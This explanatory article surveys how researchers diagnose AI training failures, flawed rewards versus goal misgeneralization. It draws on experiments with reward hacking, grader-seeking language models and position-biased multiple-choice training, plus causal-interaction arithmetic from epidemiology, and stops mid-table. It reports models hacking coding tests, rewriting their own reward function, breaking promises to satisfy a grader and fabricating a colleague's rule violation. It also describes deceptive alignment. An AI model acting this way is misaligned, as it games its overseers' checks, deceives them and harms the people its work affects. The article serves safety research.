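# When a flawed reward and a misgeneralized goal cause the same AI failure: conflicting diagnostic tests and what to do about them

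## What can go wrong in training, and which tests look for it?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does. Developers have long used it on game-playing programs and robots, and now also on the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Sometimes a system trained this way competently does things its developers never wanted. The two standard explanations are that the scoring was wrong, so the system earned credit for bad behaviour, or that the scoring was right but the system learned the wrong lesson from it. Researchers have several tests for telling these apart, but the tests can disagree, partly because both explanations can be true of the same failure.

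### Reward, policy and training distribution

The *reward* is the numerical score that the system receives for its behaviour. It can come from a person or from a program called the *reward function*. Developers may write that program by hand, or they may train a second neural network to predict how a person would rate the behaviour and use its predictions as the reward. The *policy* turns the system's observations into actions. In current systems it is a neural network, and training adjusts it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a search through the possible policies for one that maximizes the reward the system expects to receive.

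For example, *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) presents a classroom tool in which an agent (a system that acts) moves around a five-by-five grid. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the far corner, loses 10 for falling into one of two pits, and loses 0.1 for each ordinary step. Its policy is a preferred direction for every square. It starts with no information about the grid, wanders around collecting rewards and penalties, and after enough rounds walks to the corner in eight steps.

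The *training distribution* is the range of situations that the system meets in training and how often each occurs. In the grid example, training uses only one layout. A language model trains on an enormous mixture of problems and conversations, but these don't cover everything its users will bring to it. Rewards act only on behaviour in the situations that came up in training. What the policy does elsewhere depends on how it generalizes, which depends partly on its *starting tendencies*. These are the tendencies that the model brings to a stage of training from its architecture, its earlier training or the wording of the training prompt. A *disposition* is a tendency of the trained model to act in a certain way across situations, whatever produced it.

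### A boat and a coin

A *flawed reward*, or misspecified reward, is a training signal that gives credit for behaviour the designers did not want. The classic example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the boat raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet its scores averaged 20 percent above those of human players. Getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called *reward hacking*.

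*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an AI competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, even though the rewards given in training were correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) provided the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known agent played CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was correct for an agent meant to collect coins. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and skilfully made its way to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this agent to explain the term, alongside "goal misspecification", in which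 developers supply a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the one they had in mind.

In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, so an agent that just breaks down does not count. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show the difference with one agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they left its view alone but gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner past the obstacles without trouble, accumulating negative reward. It could still navigate, but its goal was to follow a partner rather than to visit the spheres in the right order.

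### Four outcomes in a new environment

These cases fit a scheme from Ngo's essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022). Take a policy that earns high reward in training, place it in a different environment without training it further, and watch what it does. There are four possibilities:

1. The policy behaves incompetently. Its capabilities have failed to generalize.
2. The policy behaves competently and does what people want.
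3. The policy behaves competently and badly, and its behaviour gets high reward under the original reward function. This is a flawed reward.
4. The policy behaves competently and badly, and its behaviour gets low reward under the original reward function. This is goal misgeneralization.

The CoinRun agent is a clear case of bad behaviour with low reward. The boat is a case of bad behaviour with high reward, but it was already circling the lagoon in its training environment. This fits Ngo's view that failures caused mainly by the reward tend to appear close to the training situations, while those caused mainly by generalization tend to appear far from them.

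A good deal hangs on the word "competently", which the scheme leaves informal. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal substitute. Let τ be a record of everything the policy saw and did in the new environment. One can ask how probable τ would be if it came from an *agent*, something that pursues some reward function R, and how probable it would be if it came from a *device*, a fixed rule d with no goal behind it:

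P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R), summing over reward functions R

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) · P(d), summing over rules d

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its records, it is more likely than not to be an agent. In a gridworld small enough to calculate this probability, a policy that kept walking to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The probability was about 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random everywhere else. The definition works here, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable as environments grow, and it requires a prior over goals that nobody knows how to choose well.

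### Scoring the behaviour under the training reward

Ngo's scheme already contains the simplest test. The investigator asks a counterfactual question: if the training reward had been running when the bad behaviour occurred, would that behaviour have scored well? If so, the usual verdict is that the reward was flawed; if not, the verdict is goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures in the same way.

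Judging how well an agent has learned requires comparing its behaviour with the best available policy. Jueng has students change the reward for falling into a pit from −10 to +5. The agent starts diving into pits, although walking to the corner is still the best policy. Under the tool's default settings, each step of delay shrinks a later reward by 5 percent, so from the starting square the walk to the corner is worth about 6.4 points and the nearest pit only about 4. The agent had found the pits first and had not explored enough to learn better. If the pit reward is raised to +20, diving becomes the best policy. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, and only the comparison with the best policy distinguishes them.

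Researchers can compute that policy exactly in a world of 25 squares but not for a language model, so the benchmark has to come from somewhere else. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the formal definition of goal misgeneralization given above never specifies what counts as low reward. Ngo notes that when the new environment is very unlike the old one, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the original reward function to it. The verdict can then depend on which one the investigator picks.

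### Retraining under a repaired reward

A *retraining test* is meant to show whether the system would have failed if the reward had been sound. The investigator fixes the reward, retrains the model either from scratch or from its current state, and checks whether the failure remains. People usually blame the reward if the failure disappears, and the disposition and any starting tendencies behind it if the failure remains.

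*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports experiments in which language models learn to reward-hack in an environment with exploitable scoring and are then tested for misbehaviour on separate evaluations. Reward hacking made this wider misbehaviour worse. Training in robust environments, where the hacks no longer worked, reduced it. So did *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable there. The first result would usually suggest that the reward was at fault, but the second was achieved without fixing the reward. A failure that goes away under a better reward may therefore also go away under a different prompt.

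Ngo suggests grading the test by how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the misbehaviour. If a few easily corrected data points had a big effect on the misbehaviour, the reward was at fault. If a bias towards misbehaviour was so strong that almost no change to the rewards would have prevented it, the fault lies in how the policy generalizes.

CoinRun shows a limit of the test, because its reward function had nothing to repair. Langosco and colleagues kept the reward the same and changed the training levels. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of them greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin.

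### Shifting the situation

A *distribution-shift test* keeps the trained model fixed and changes its environment. The investigator separates two things that always occurred together in training and observes which one the model's behaviour follows. For example, if an agent was trained with a coin always at the right end of the level, the investigator moves the coin and checks whether the agent still runs to the right. If the agent competently pursues the wrong thing, the usual diagnosis is goal misgeneralization.

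Moving the coin shows that the agent was not pursuing the coin, but it doesn't show what the agent was pursuing instead, because running to the right and running to the end wall still look alike. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. A careful test also has to rule out incompetence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses "distinguishing levels", which separate the intended goal from a proxy, and backs up its results by checking that the policies perform capably on ordinary levels and score well on the proxy goal in the distinguishing ones.

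A test of a language model may work by changing what the model believes. A model that does what its users want and a model that does whatever its *grader* (the automated process that scores its outputs) will reward behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. To distinguish the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, train two copies of a model on synthetic documents. One copy reads that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other reads the reverse. Both copies then face a coding task that they can complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

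The models were snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 and had no safety training. A late snapshot broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it had read that the grader rewards completion, and 9 percent of the time when it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. This is good evidence that the model tended to follow the grader and that this tendency grew over the run, but it doesn't show whether the rewards in that run were sound.

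### Examining reasoning and internal states

The remaining test uses *internal evidence* about why a model acted. This evidence can come from the model's written reasoning, its activations (the numbers passing through the network as it runs) or its gradients (how sensitive an output is to each input). Investigators use it to judge whether the model would have acted differently without a particular consideration. If they find traces of an unintended goal, they usually attribute the failure to the learned disposition. They usually call the failure reward hacking when they find the model working out how to satisfy a faulty check, and then look for the fault in the check.

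The CoinRun agent has a component called the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images and found that its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference. An analysis of gradients also found that the end wall influenced the estimate at least as much as the coin did. These results fit the agent's behaviour. But the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, whereas the agent ran straight on when the wall was permeable, so the critic and the part of the network that chooses actions had learned different wrong goals.

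Written reasoning is easier to read but no safer to rely on. In targeted tests of two o3 snapshots, Højmark and colleagues found explicit reasoning about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent, so some of those actions came without any written reasoning about graders. They think what matters is how the model would have acted if it had believed something different about the grader, and that the way to find out is to change that belief.

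### When both explanations are true

Investigators usually attribute a failure either to the reward or to what the model learned. This *single-locus attribution* assumes that the failure had one cause, and there is no good reason to assume that in advance. Bengio and colleagues consider it entirely possible for developers to specify a goal imperfectly and for the system then to generalize badly as well, though they add that either fault is enough for misalignment. Ngo grants that training rewards and the biases that govern generalization both contribute to every action a policy takes. On that view, attributing a failure to one of them can only mean that it contributed more than the other.

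*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) divides the causes of misaligned behaviour into incorrect inputs to training and flawed cognition from other causes, but warns that the categories may not separate clearly. For example, it lists two possible reasons why an assistant might praise any argument its user likes. Raters may have given better marks to answers that matched their own views, which is a flawed reward. Some part of the model may also infer the user's feelings and bend its evaluation to suit them, which is a disposition. The paper also cites an experiment in which models trained where they could get away with minor gaming, such as flattery, occasionally went on to tamper with their own code and rewrite their reward function.

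OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case from a deployed product, in which models began to use goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 percent of its responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. When the investigators compared outputs for the same tasks, the reward meant to encourage that personality scored the versions with creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited. By the scoring test, this is a flawed reward. But that reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, and over training, mentions of the creatures increased at nearly the same relative rate in samples without it. Some of this output then became part of the data for later training. GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, used the words more than its predecessor did.

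According to OpenAI, goblins appeared in ordinary answers only because the reward favoured creatures in Nerdy conversations and the model carried that habit into other conversations. An investigator who looked only at Nerdy conversations would blame the reward, while one who looked only at ordinary conversations would blame generalization, because the Nerdy reward had never scored the habit there.

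## How can a flawed reward and a misgeneralized disposition cause one failure together?

In the goblin case, a flawed reward created a habit, which then spread to conversations that the reward had never scored. Two causes can also combine in other ways to produce a failure. How they combine determines what happens when a developer removes only one of them.

### Four structures

Discussions of joint causation often start with a forest fire. Lightning hits a dry forest, and an arsonist also throws a match into it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) gives two versions of the story. In the conjunctive version, the forest burns only if both things happen. In the disjunctive version, either is enough. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it doesn't, and define M for the match and F for the fire in the same way:

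conjunctive: F = min(L, M)

disjunctive: F = max(L, M)

If L and M are both 1, the forest burns in both versions, so the fire alone can't distinguish them. A causal diagram can't either, since *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) uses the same diagram for both, with one arrow to the fire from each cause. The versions differ in what would have happened if one cause had been missing.

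A flawed reward and a bad starting tendency can take the place of the match and the lightning. Suppose a developer rewards a coding assistant for programs that pass a set of tests, a program that quits before the tests run counts as passing, and only a model already inclined to look for ways around a check ever tries quitting early. The failure then needs both causes. Without that inclination, the model never tries quitting early, so it never gets the undeserved reward. If the tests were sound, a model with the inclination would try quitting early, get no reward and stop doing it.

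Shah and colleagues describe a much more serious failure of this kind, *deceptive alignment*, in which a system knowingly pursues a long-term goal its developers don't want and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. They think this requires a flawed specification, goal misgeneralization and enough capability to plan. They expect systems to become capable enough and consider flawed specifications hard to avoid, but are least certain about whether goals will misgeneralize in this way.

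In other cases either cause alone is enough to produce the failure. Suppose an assistant praises weak business plans. Raters in the latest stage of training gave higher marks to praise, which would have been enough to teach the habit. But the model had already picked up the habit from promotional writing in its earlier training data. More careful raters would not have removed it if the latest stage included no business plans where they could correct it.

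In a *chain*, the flawed reward creates a disposition, which then spreads to other situations. For example, *Shallow Beliefs* trained a language model on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a program could still pass by quitting early or hard-coding the expected outputs. It then evaluated the model in quite different situations. In one, the model was a trading assistant that would gain influence if one more human portfolio manager was found to have broken securities rules, and it could fabricate the violation. Misbehaviour across the full set of evaluations rose only in runs that learned to hack the coding tests, although the reward had never encouraged framing a colleague.

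In a *loop*, a starting tendency leads the model to an exploit, the flawed reward reinforces the exploit, and the tendency grows stronger. Suppose a model quits early in 1 attempt out of 50. If that attempt earns a reward and most of the others don't, training makes quitting early more common, so the next round contains more such attempts to reward.

*Shallow Beliefs* offers some evidence for this too. In some runs, the experimenters first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then learned to hack faster and more reliably, and nearly all of these runs were hacking after 10 to 15 steps of reinforcement learning. The loop eventually stopped, however. Runs that learned to hack were doing so almost 100 percent of the time by the end, with or without the documents. The training method updates the model based on differences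 between the scores of several attempts at the same problem, so the model has almost nothing left to learn once every attempt is a successful hack.

These structures overlap because chains and loops describe the order of events, and a chain may or may not need both causes. The chain in *Shallow Beliefs* seems to need both. With inoculation prompting, the model still hacked, but it scored about the same on the misbehaviour tests as models that had never hacked. So the spread from hacking to other misbehaviour depended on something besides the reward. The paper attributes the spread to an association between reward hacking and general misbehaviour that the model had probably learned in its original training.

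### Varying the second factor

An experimenter can switch between a flawed and a sound reward fairly easily, for example by closing the loopholes in a coding environment. A disposition looks harder to switch because training produces it, and nobody can give a trained model a different disposition while keeping everything that training did to it.

The solution is to vary the starting tendency instead, by using a different model, giving the same model different earlier training, or changing the prompt it sees during the rewarded stage. Everything else about that stage stays the same, including the choice between flawed and sound reward.

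Each of these interventions has a weakness. Two starting models may differ in skill as well as tendency, so one may miss an exploit because it is less capable. A training prompt that permits hacking may also speed it up, which changes the attempts that the reward scores. Earlier training may not instil what the experimenter intended. *Shallow Beliefs* used synthetic documents to try to make later hacking harmless, and the model described hacking more favourably after training on them, even when challenged. Yet once it had learned to hack, it was more misaligned than a hacking model that had not been trained on the documents. An experimenter who relied on its answers to direct questions would have misjudged its starting tendency.

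An investigator also needs to set the tendency before the rewarded stage begins, rather than sort models by the disposition they have afterwards, because in a chain the reward partly produces the later disposition. Medical researchers face the same difficulty. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* examines whether smoking contributes to strokes by widening very small veins called venules. Its method includes a separate term, *mediated interaction*, for the combined effect of smoking and the widening that smoking has caused. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* warns that separate analyses of mediation and interaction give inaccurate estimates when one variable plays both roles. An investigator who treated the final disposition as a rival explanation to the reward would have the same problem, and could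 blame the disposition for harm that began with the reward.

### The four-cell table

Suppose a laboratory trains four models, one for each combination of reward and starting tendency, and gives all of them the same 1,000 test tasks. The failure rates in this *four-cell table* are invented:

| | Bad starting tendency | Good starting tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed reward | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Sound reward | 0.05 | 0.01 |

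The laboratory wants to explain why the model fails on 40% of the tasks. One investigator repairs the reward and retrains. The failure rate falls by 35 percentage points, to 5%, so the investigator blames the reward for seven-eighths of the failures. A colleague leaves the reward alone and repairs the starting tendency. The rate falls by 30 points, to 10%, so the colleague blames the tendency for three-quarters of the failures.

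Both investigators have done their experiments correctly. But between them they have accounted for 0.65, and there was only 0.40 to account for.

Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem. Pearce and Greenland (2022) illustrate it with a hypothetical group of 1,000 people. If everyone both smokes and has been exposed to asbestos, 35 develop lung cancer, compared with 10 if they only smoke, 5 if they have only been exposed to asbestos, and 1 if neither applies. Removing smoking prevents 30 of the 35 cases, and removing asbestos prevents 25. These add up to more than 35 because 21 of the cases require both exposures, so removing either one prevents them and they are counted twice.

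The corresponding number for the four models comes from the formula for *interaction*. Let p11 be the failure rate with both faults, p10 the rate with only the flawed reward, p01 the rate with only the bad tendency, and p00 the rate with neither. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, take the effect of both factors together and subtract the effect of each one alone:

(p11 − p00) − [(p10 − p00) + (p01 − p00)] = p11 − p10 − p01 + p00

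For the invented rates, this gives:

0.40 − 0.10 − 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.26

*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* uses the same expression for trials in which patients receive one of two treatments, both, or neither.

If the two faults had simply added up, the model with both would have failed on 0.14 of the tasks: the baseline of 0.01, plus 0.09 for the flawed reward and 0.04 for the bad tendency. It actually failed on 0.40. The extra 0.26 appears only when both faults are present, so repairing either one removes it. The first investigator's 0.35 is 0.09 plus 0.26, and the colleague's 0.30 is 0.04 plus 0.26, so both have counted the same 0.26. This doesn't settle whether it makes sense to divide that 0.26 into shares of blame.

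An interaction can be positive on one scale and negative on another. In the invented table, the flawed reward alone multiplies the baseline failure rate by 10, and the bad tendency alone multiplies it by 5. Together they would multiply it by 14 if their effects added and by 50 if their effects multiplied. The actual factor is 40, so the interaction is positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative scale. VanderWeele and Knol show the same reversal in real data on smoking, asbestos and lung cancer, where the additive interaction is about 3 extra cases per 100 people, but the joint risk ratio is 0.78 times the product of the separate ones.

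They also point out that if both factors have any effect, the two must interact on at least one of the two scales. Saying that a reward and a tendency "interact" is therefore not very informative. A developer who wants to know how many failures a repair would prevent needs the additive scale, because it counts failures.

If neither fault ever prevents a failure, the additive figure also implies that on at least 26 percent of the tasks, the model fails with both faults but would not fail with just one. VanderWeele and Knol call this a *sufficient cause interaction*, and they stress that assuming a cause never prevents the outcome is a strong assumption. It is plausible for smoking and lung cancer, since smoking presumably never protects anyone from the disease, but less plausible for alcohol and stroke, because alcohol may cause strokes in some people and prevent them in others.

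The assumption could also fail for AI training. A prompt that permits hacking can make a model hack sooner but misbehave less elsewhere, so whether the prompt is harmful or protective depends on which failure the investigator counts. The invented example hardly depends on the assumption. Without it, the minimum is p11 − p10 − p01, or 0.25.

### When each cause hides the other

Now keep the first and last rates and change the two in between. These numbers are also invented:

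| | Bad starting tendency | Good starting tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed reward | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Sound reward | 0.37 | 0.01 |

Repairing only the reward removes 0.03, and repairing only the tendency removes 0.02, but repairing both removes 0.39. A laboratory that tried each repair separately would probably conclude that neither the reward nor the tendency contributed much to the failure, and would look for another cause. The interaction is 0.40 − 0.38 − 0.37 + 0.01 = −0.34. It is negative because either cause alone can produce most of the failure.

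This case is like a forest fire that either an arsonist's match or lightning would have started alone. Under the simplest test of causation, the match is a cause only if the fire would not have happened without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) explains that the match fails this test because the lightning would have started the fire anyway, and the lightning fails for the same reason. The definition of causality the paper presents avoids this result by allowing the test to be applied under a contingency. If the arsonist had not dropped the match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning counts as a cause. The match counts as a cause by the same reasoning.

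The equivalent for a trained model is to repair the tendency first and then measure the effect of repairing the reward. With the tendency already repaired, repairing the reward lowers the failure rate from 0.38 to 0.01. An investigator can see this drop only by training the fourth cell's model, which has both repairs. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* reaches a similar result by a different method. In the version of the fire example where either cause is enough to start the fire, the lightning and the match each fail the test alone, and only the pair passes.

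*Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) shows how redundancy can distort an otherwise perfect study. In its hypothetical example, 100 people have a certain gene deletion and 100 others are identical except that they lack it. After 12 years, 5 people with the deletion and 3 without it have liver cancer, a risk ratio of about 1.7.

But the deletion contributed to three of the five cancers. One of those three people would have developed the disease later anyway, from hepatitis C, alcohol and another factor combined. Without the deletion, only two of the five people would have become ill when they did, which gives a ratio of 2.5. If one more of the five had had a second set of causes sufficient for the disease, the study would have reported a ratio of 1.25, even though the deletion had caused just as many cancers.

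The distortion arises because the second cause has time to act before the researcher compares the groups. Retraining tests can have the same problem if investigators look only at the finished model. In *Shallow Beliefs*, the synthetic documents made hacking start earlier, but among runs that learned to hack, the final hacking rates were almost the same with and without them. Someone who compared only those rates would have concluded that the documents had no effect on hacking. Measuring the failure throughout training makes this mistake less likely.

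Redundancy is more common when two routes to a failure share an ingredient. Gatto and Campbell consider an exposed person who needs three further ingredients to complete two separate routes to a disease. If each ingredient is independently present in 40 percent of people, 6.4 percent have all three. If the routes share one of these ingredients, the person needs only two, which 16 percent of people have. Something similar could easily happen in AI training, where a flawed reward and a bad starting tendency might each lead to cheating only if the model can recognize the tests. A model that can recognize them is then open to both routes.

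### What a single table leaves open

A four-cell table doesn't show the order of events. Pearce and Greenland imagine a person who smokes only between the ages of 18 and 20, handles asbestos from 45 to 65, and gets lung cancer because of both, even though the exposures were 25 years apart. Similarly, the rates in the first table could come from a chain, from a loop, or from two faults that were present from the start and never affected each other. To tell these apart, an investigator has to follow the models through training and see which change came first.

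The mechanism is also unresolved. VanderWeele and Knol describe a disease that needs two independent stages, each with a 1 percent chance of occurring. One factor raises the chance of the first stage to 2 percent, and another raises the chance of the second to 5 percent. The risk of disease is 0.01 percent with neither factor, 0.02 or 0.05 percent with one, and 0.10 percent with both. The additive interaction is 0.04 percentage points, even though neither factor changes the other's effect on its stage.

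An AI failure could have two stages of this kind. A flawed reward might make a model more likely to learn a trick, and the model's starting tendency might make it more likely to use the trick outside training. The laboratory would find a positive interaction but would be wrong to infer that the reward had strengthened the tendency.

Finally, the rates are averages, and different mixtures of cases can produce the same average. Pearce and Greenland show this with two people, and their example also works with two test tasks. Suppose a model fails on task A if it has either fault, and on task B only if it has both. Each fault alone then produces a failure rate of 50 percent, and both together produce 100 percent. Now suppose the model fails on task A exactly when the reward is flawed, and on task B exactly when the tendency is bad. The rates are the same, and the interaction is again zero, but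 only the first scenario includes a task on which failure requires both faults. With two factors, there are 16 possible patterns for a single task, and four averages are not enough to work out how common each pattern is.

Epidemiologists can't observe the same person both with and without a lifetime of smoking, but AI researchers can give the same task to all four models and record the results task by task. This would separate the two mixtures above. It works less well if a model's answers vary between attempts, because each task then has a probability of failure in each cell instead of a fixed pattern of success and failure.

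Repeating the training can also change the result. In *Shallow Beliefs*, five runs that learned to hack under the same conditions had misalignment scores from 0.25 to 0.36. A lab that trained only one model per cell could mistake a difference of that size for the effect of a repair.

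## What do the tests say when every reward was correct?

To fill in a four-cell table, an investigator has to decide whether each reward is flawed or sound, which can be hard. In two recent experiments, researchers rewarded only correct or honest answers, and the models still learned bad behaviors.

### An exam on which the answer is always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models on multiple-choice versions of questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote three wrong options for each question, based on common mistakes. The training set had 1,266 questions, and a separate test set had 135.

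The training set had two versions, which differed only in where the right answer appeared. One shuffled it among options A, B, C and D, and the other always put it at A. All the labels in both versions were correct.

The researchers trained ten models from three families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3), with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They used three random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a training run. A model earned reward for choosing the correct option and for using the required format. It earned nothing for good reasoning, or for choosing the option that its reasoning supported. In the three stages of training, the model first gave only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and finally reasoning followed by a letter. The test used this last format.

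On the second version, a model could earn full marks by solving every problem or by always choosing A. Every score was correct, but the reward was *confounded* because both strategies earned the same scores.

The correct answers to the test questions were in random positions. After training on the always-A version, Qwen2.5-1.5B (a model with 1.5 billion parameters) chose A about 99 percent of the time and scored roughly 26 percent, barely better than guessing. After training on shuffled answers, the same model chose A 33 percent of the time and scored 67 percent. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82 percent to 31 percent, while its rate of choosing A rose from 26 percent to 94 percent. The bias toward A grew during training rather than simply being there from the start, and how fast it grew varied between models and between seeds.

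The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and rarely used the shortcut under the same reward. Size alone can't explain this, since Llama 3.1-8B was the second-largest model in the study.

### Why the same reward had different effects

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, offer a simplified picture of training that suggests an explanation. Treat a language model as a mixture of several policies π₁, π₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1. The probability of response y to prompt x is then:

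π(y | x) = Σ wᵢ · πᵢ(y | x)

If policy i has weight wᵢ in the mixture and earns an average reward of rᵢ in training, the mixture earns Σ wᵢ · rᵢ. Training changes only the weights, in the direction that raises this total fastest. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy earning less than the highest reward eventually goes to zero. If several policies tie for the highest reward and others earn less, a tied policy that starts with more weight than another gains on it.

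Neither team applies this to the always-A experiment, but doing so is straightforward. Suppose a model mixes two policies. One tries to solve the problems and gets a fraction *a* of them right. The other always chooses A, which is right every time. If w is the weight on always choosing A, the log-odds of that policy, log(w / (1 − w)), grow at the rate:

2 · w · (1 − w) · (1 − a)

The last factor is the share of problems that the model can't solve. It is 0.33 for a model that solves 67 percent of them and 0.02 for one that solves 98 percent, so from the same starting weight the habit grows about 16 times faster in the weaker model. The shortcut adds little reward when a model gets most answers right without it. If the larger Qwen2.5 models could already solve nearly everything in the training set, this would explain their resistance. It is also compatible with the collapse of a Llama model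 that could solve only about 82 percent. But real training also changes the policies themselves, so the calculation shows only that the explanation is plausible.

Barzdukas and colleagues also built a model whose starting tendencies almost completely determined the outcome. They prefixed multiple-choice questions with "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", then fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on 1,500 sample responses from two characters. Alice answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and Bob does the opposite. The resulting model responded as each character about half the time.

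The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model on 480 questions, all with the A label, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy on A-labelled questions rose from 40 to 63 percent. On identical questions with the B label, it fell from 40 percent to zero, because the model now almost always answered as Alice. The model refused B-labelled questions because of a habit the researchers had given it beforehand. The rewards had not discouraged it from answering them.

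Chance can determine which habit a model learns. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports on more than 1,000 agents trained in a simple maze and then given an ambiguous choice between following a colour and following a shape. Their preferences could change if otherwise identical training was repeated with a different random seed.

### The right number and the wrong letter

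After always-A training, the models often reasoned correctly even when their final answers were wrong, which suggests that the training had not destroyed their mathematical ability. In one question, juice box A costs $4, B costs $5 more than A, and C costs $7 more than A, and the task is to find how much more C costs than B. Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that B costs $9, C costs $11, and the difference is $2, which was option D, but it then chose option A, which was 3.

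Mishra and colleagues call this *reasoning-answer decoupling*, and they measured it in two ways. A mechanical check extracted the final number from the reasoning and counted the cases where that number was correct but the chosen option was wrong. They also had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether the reasoning supported the right solution. The table gives the percentage of test questions with decoupling for four of the models, first by the mechanical check and then by the judge.

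| Model | Trained on shuffled answers | Trained with the answer always at A | After 200 further steps on shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 / 11.4 | 28.6 / 42.7 | 17.8 / 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0 / 5.7 | 19.3 / 65.9 | 0 / 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2 / 2.5 | 1.7 / 5.4 | 0 / 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5 / 2.2 | 15.6 / 29.1 | 1.2 / 11.1 |

Both measures rose sharply in the models that collapsed, but they gave different estimates of how common the problem was. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge found decoupling on a remarkable 66 percent of questions, while the mechanical check found less than a third as many cases. A model that always chose A would be wrong on about 75 percent of the questions, so the judge's figure would mean that the model had solved most of the problems it then got wrong. The judge may well overcount, at least in weak models. For Gemma 3-1B, it found decoupling on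 31 percent of questions even after training on shuffled answers, compared with 6 percent by the mechanical check.

The order of the training stages may have contributed. In the first two stages, the models gave a letter before writing any reasoning, so they could have learned to answer A before a later stage had them reason first. But the order can't be the whole explanation, because the models trained on shuffled answers went through the same stages, and those in the table showed far less decoupling.

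The reasoning led to the right number, but the choice followed the letter A. This decoupling rules out a simple loss of ability. It also makes the word "goal" hard to apply, as the mismatch inside the CoinRun agent did, because there may be no single goal for a test to find.

### Swapping the options and training further

To see how far the habit reached, the researchers asked the models to choose between a career of killing people for money and one of honest work. They sampled each model 50 times. The Qwen2.5-1.5B model with always-A training chose killing 84 percent of the time when it was option A, but never when the researchers swapped the two options and changed nothing else. The original model and the one trained on shuffled answers chose killing at most 4 percent of the time in either position.

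The swap shows that this model was choosing by position and had not come to prefer the harmful option. But this result comes from a single question, and no other model reacted so strongly. Qwen2.5-3B went from 4 to 26 percent with the harmful option at A, and most of the larger models stayed near zero.

The model's habit of choosing A also appeared on ordinary questions in other subjects. The researchers tested it on 50 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, on topics such as biology, logic and management. Depending on the seed, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 72 to 80 percent of them after always-A training and on 24 to 32 percent after training on shuffled answers.

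Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with shuffled answers. Some returned to near-normal behaviour on the mathematics test, while others still chose A too often. The habit was harder to remove outside mathematics. Two Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84 percent of the MMLU questions, and two Llama 3.2-3B runs did so on 76 and 72 percent. On the career question, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose killing 70 percent of the time when that was option A. With 50 questions or samples, small differences mean little, but a return to normal would have been easy to see.

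An investigator who ran every test on this experiment would get the following results:

| Test | Result | Usual verdict |
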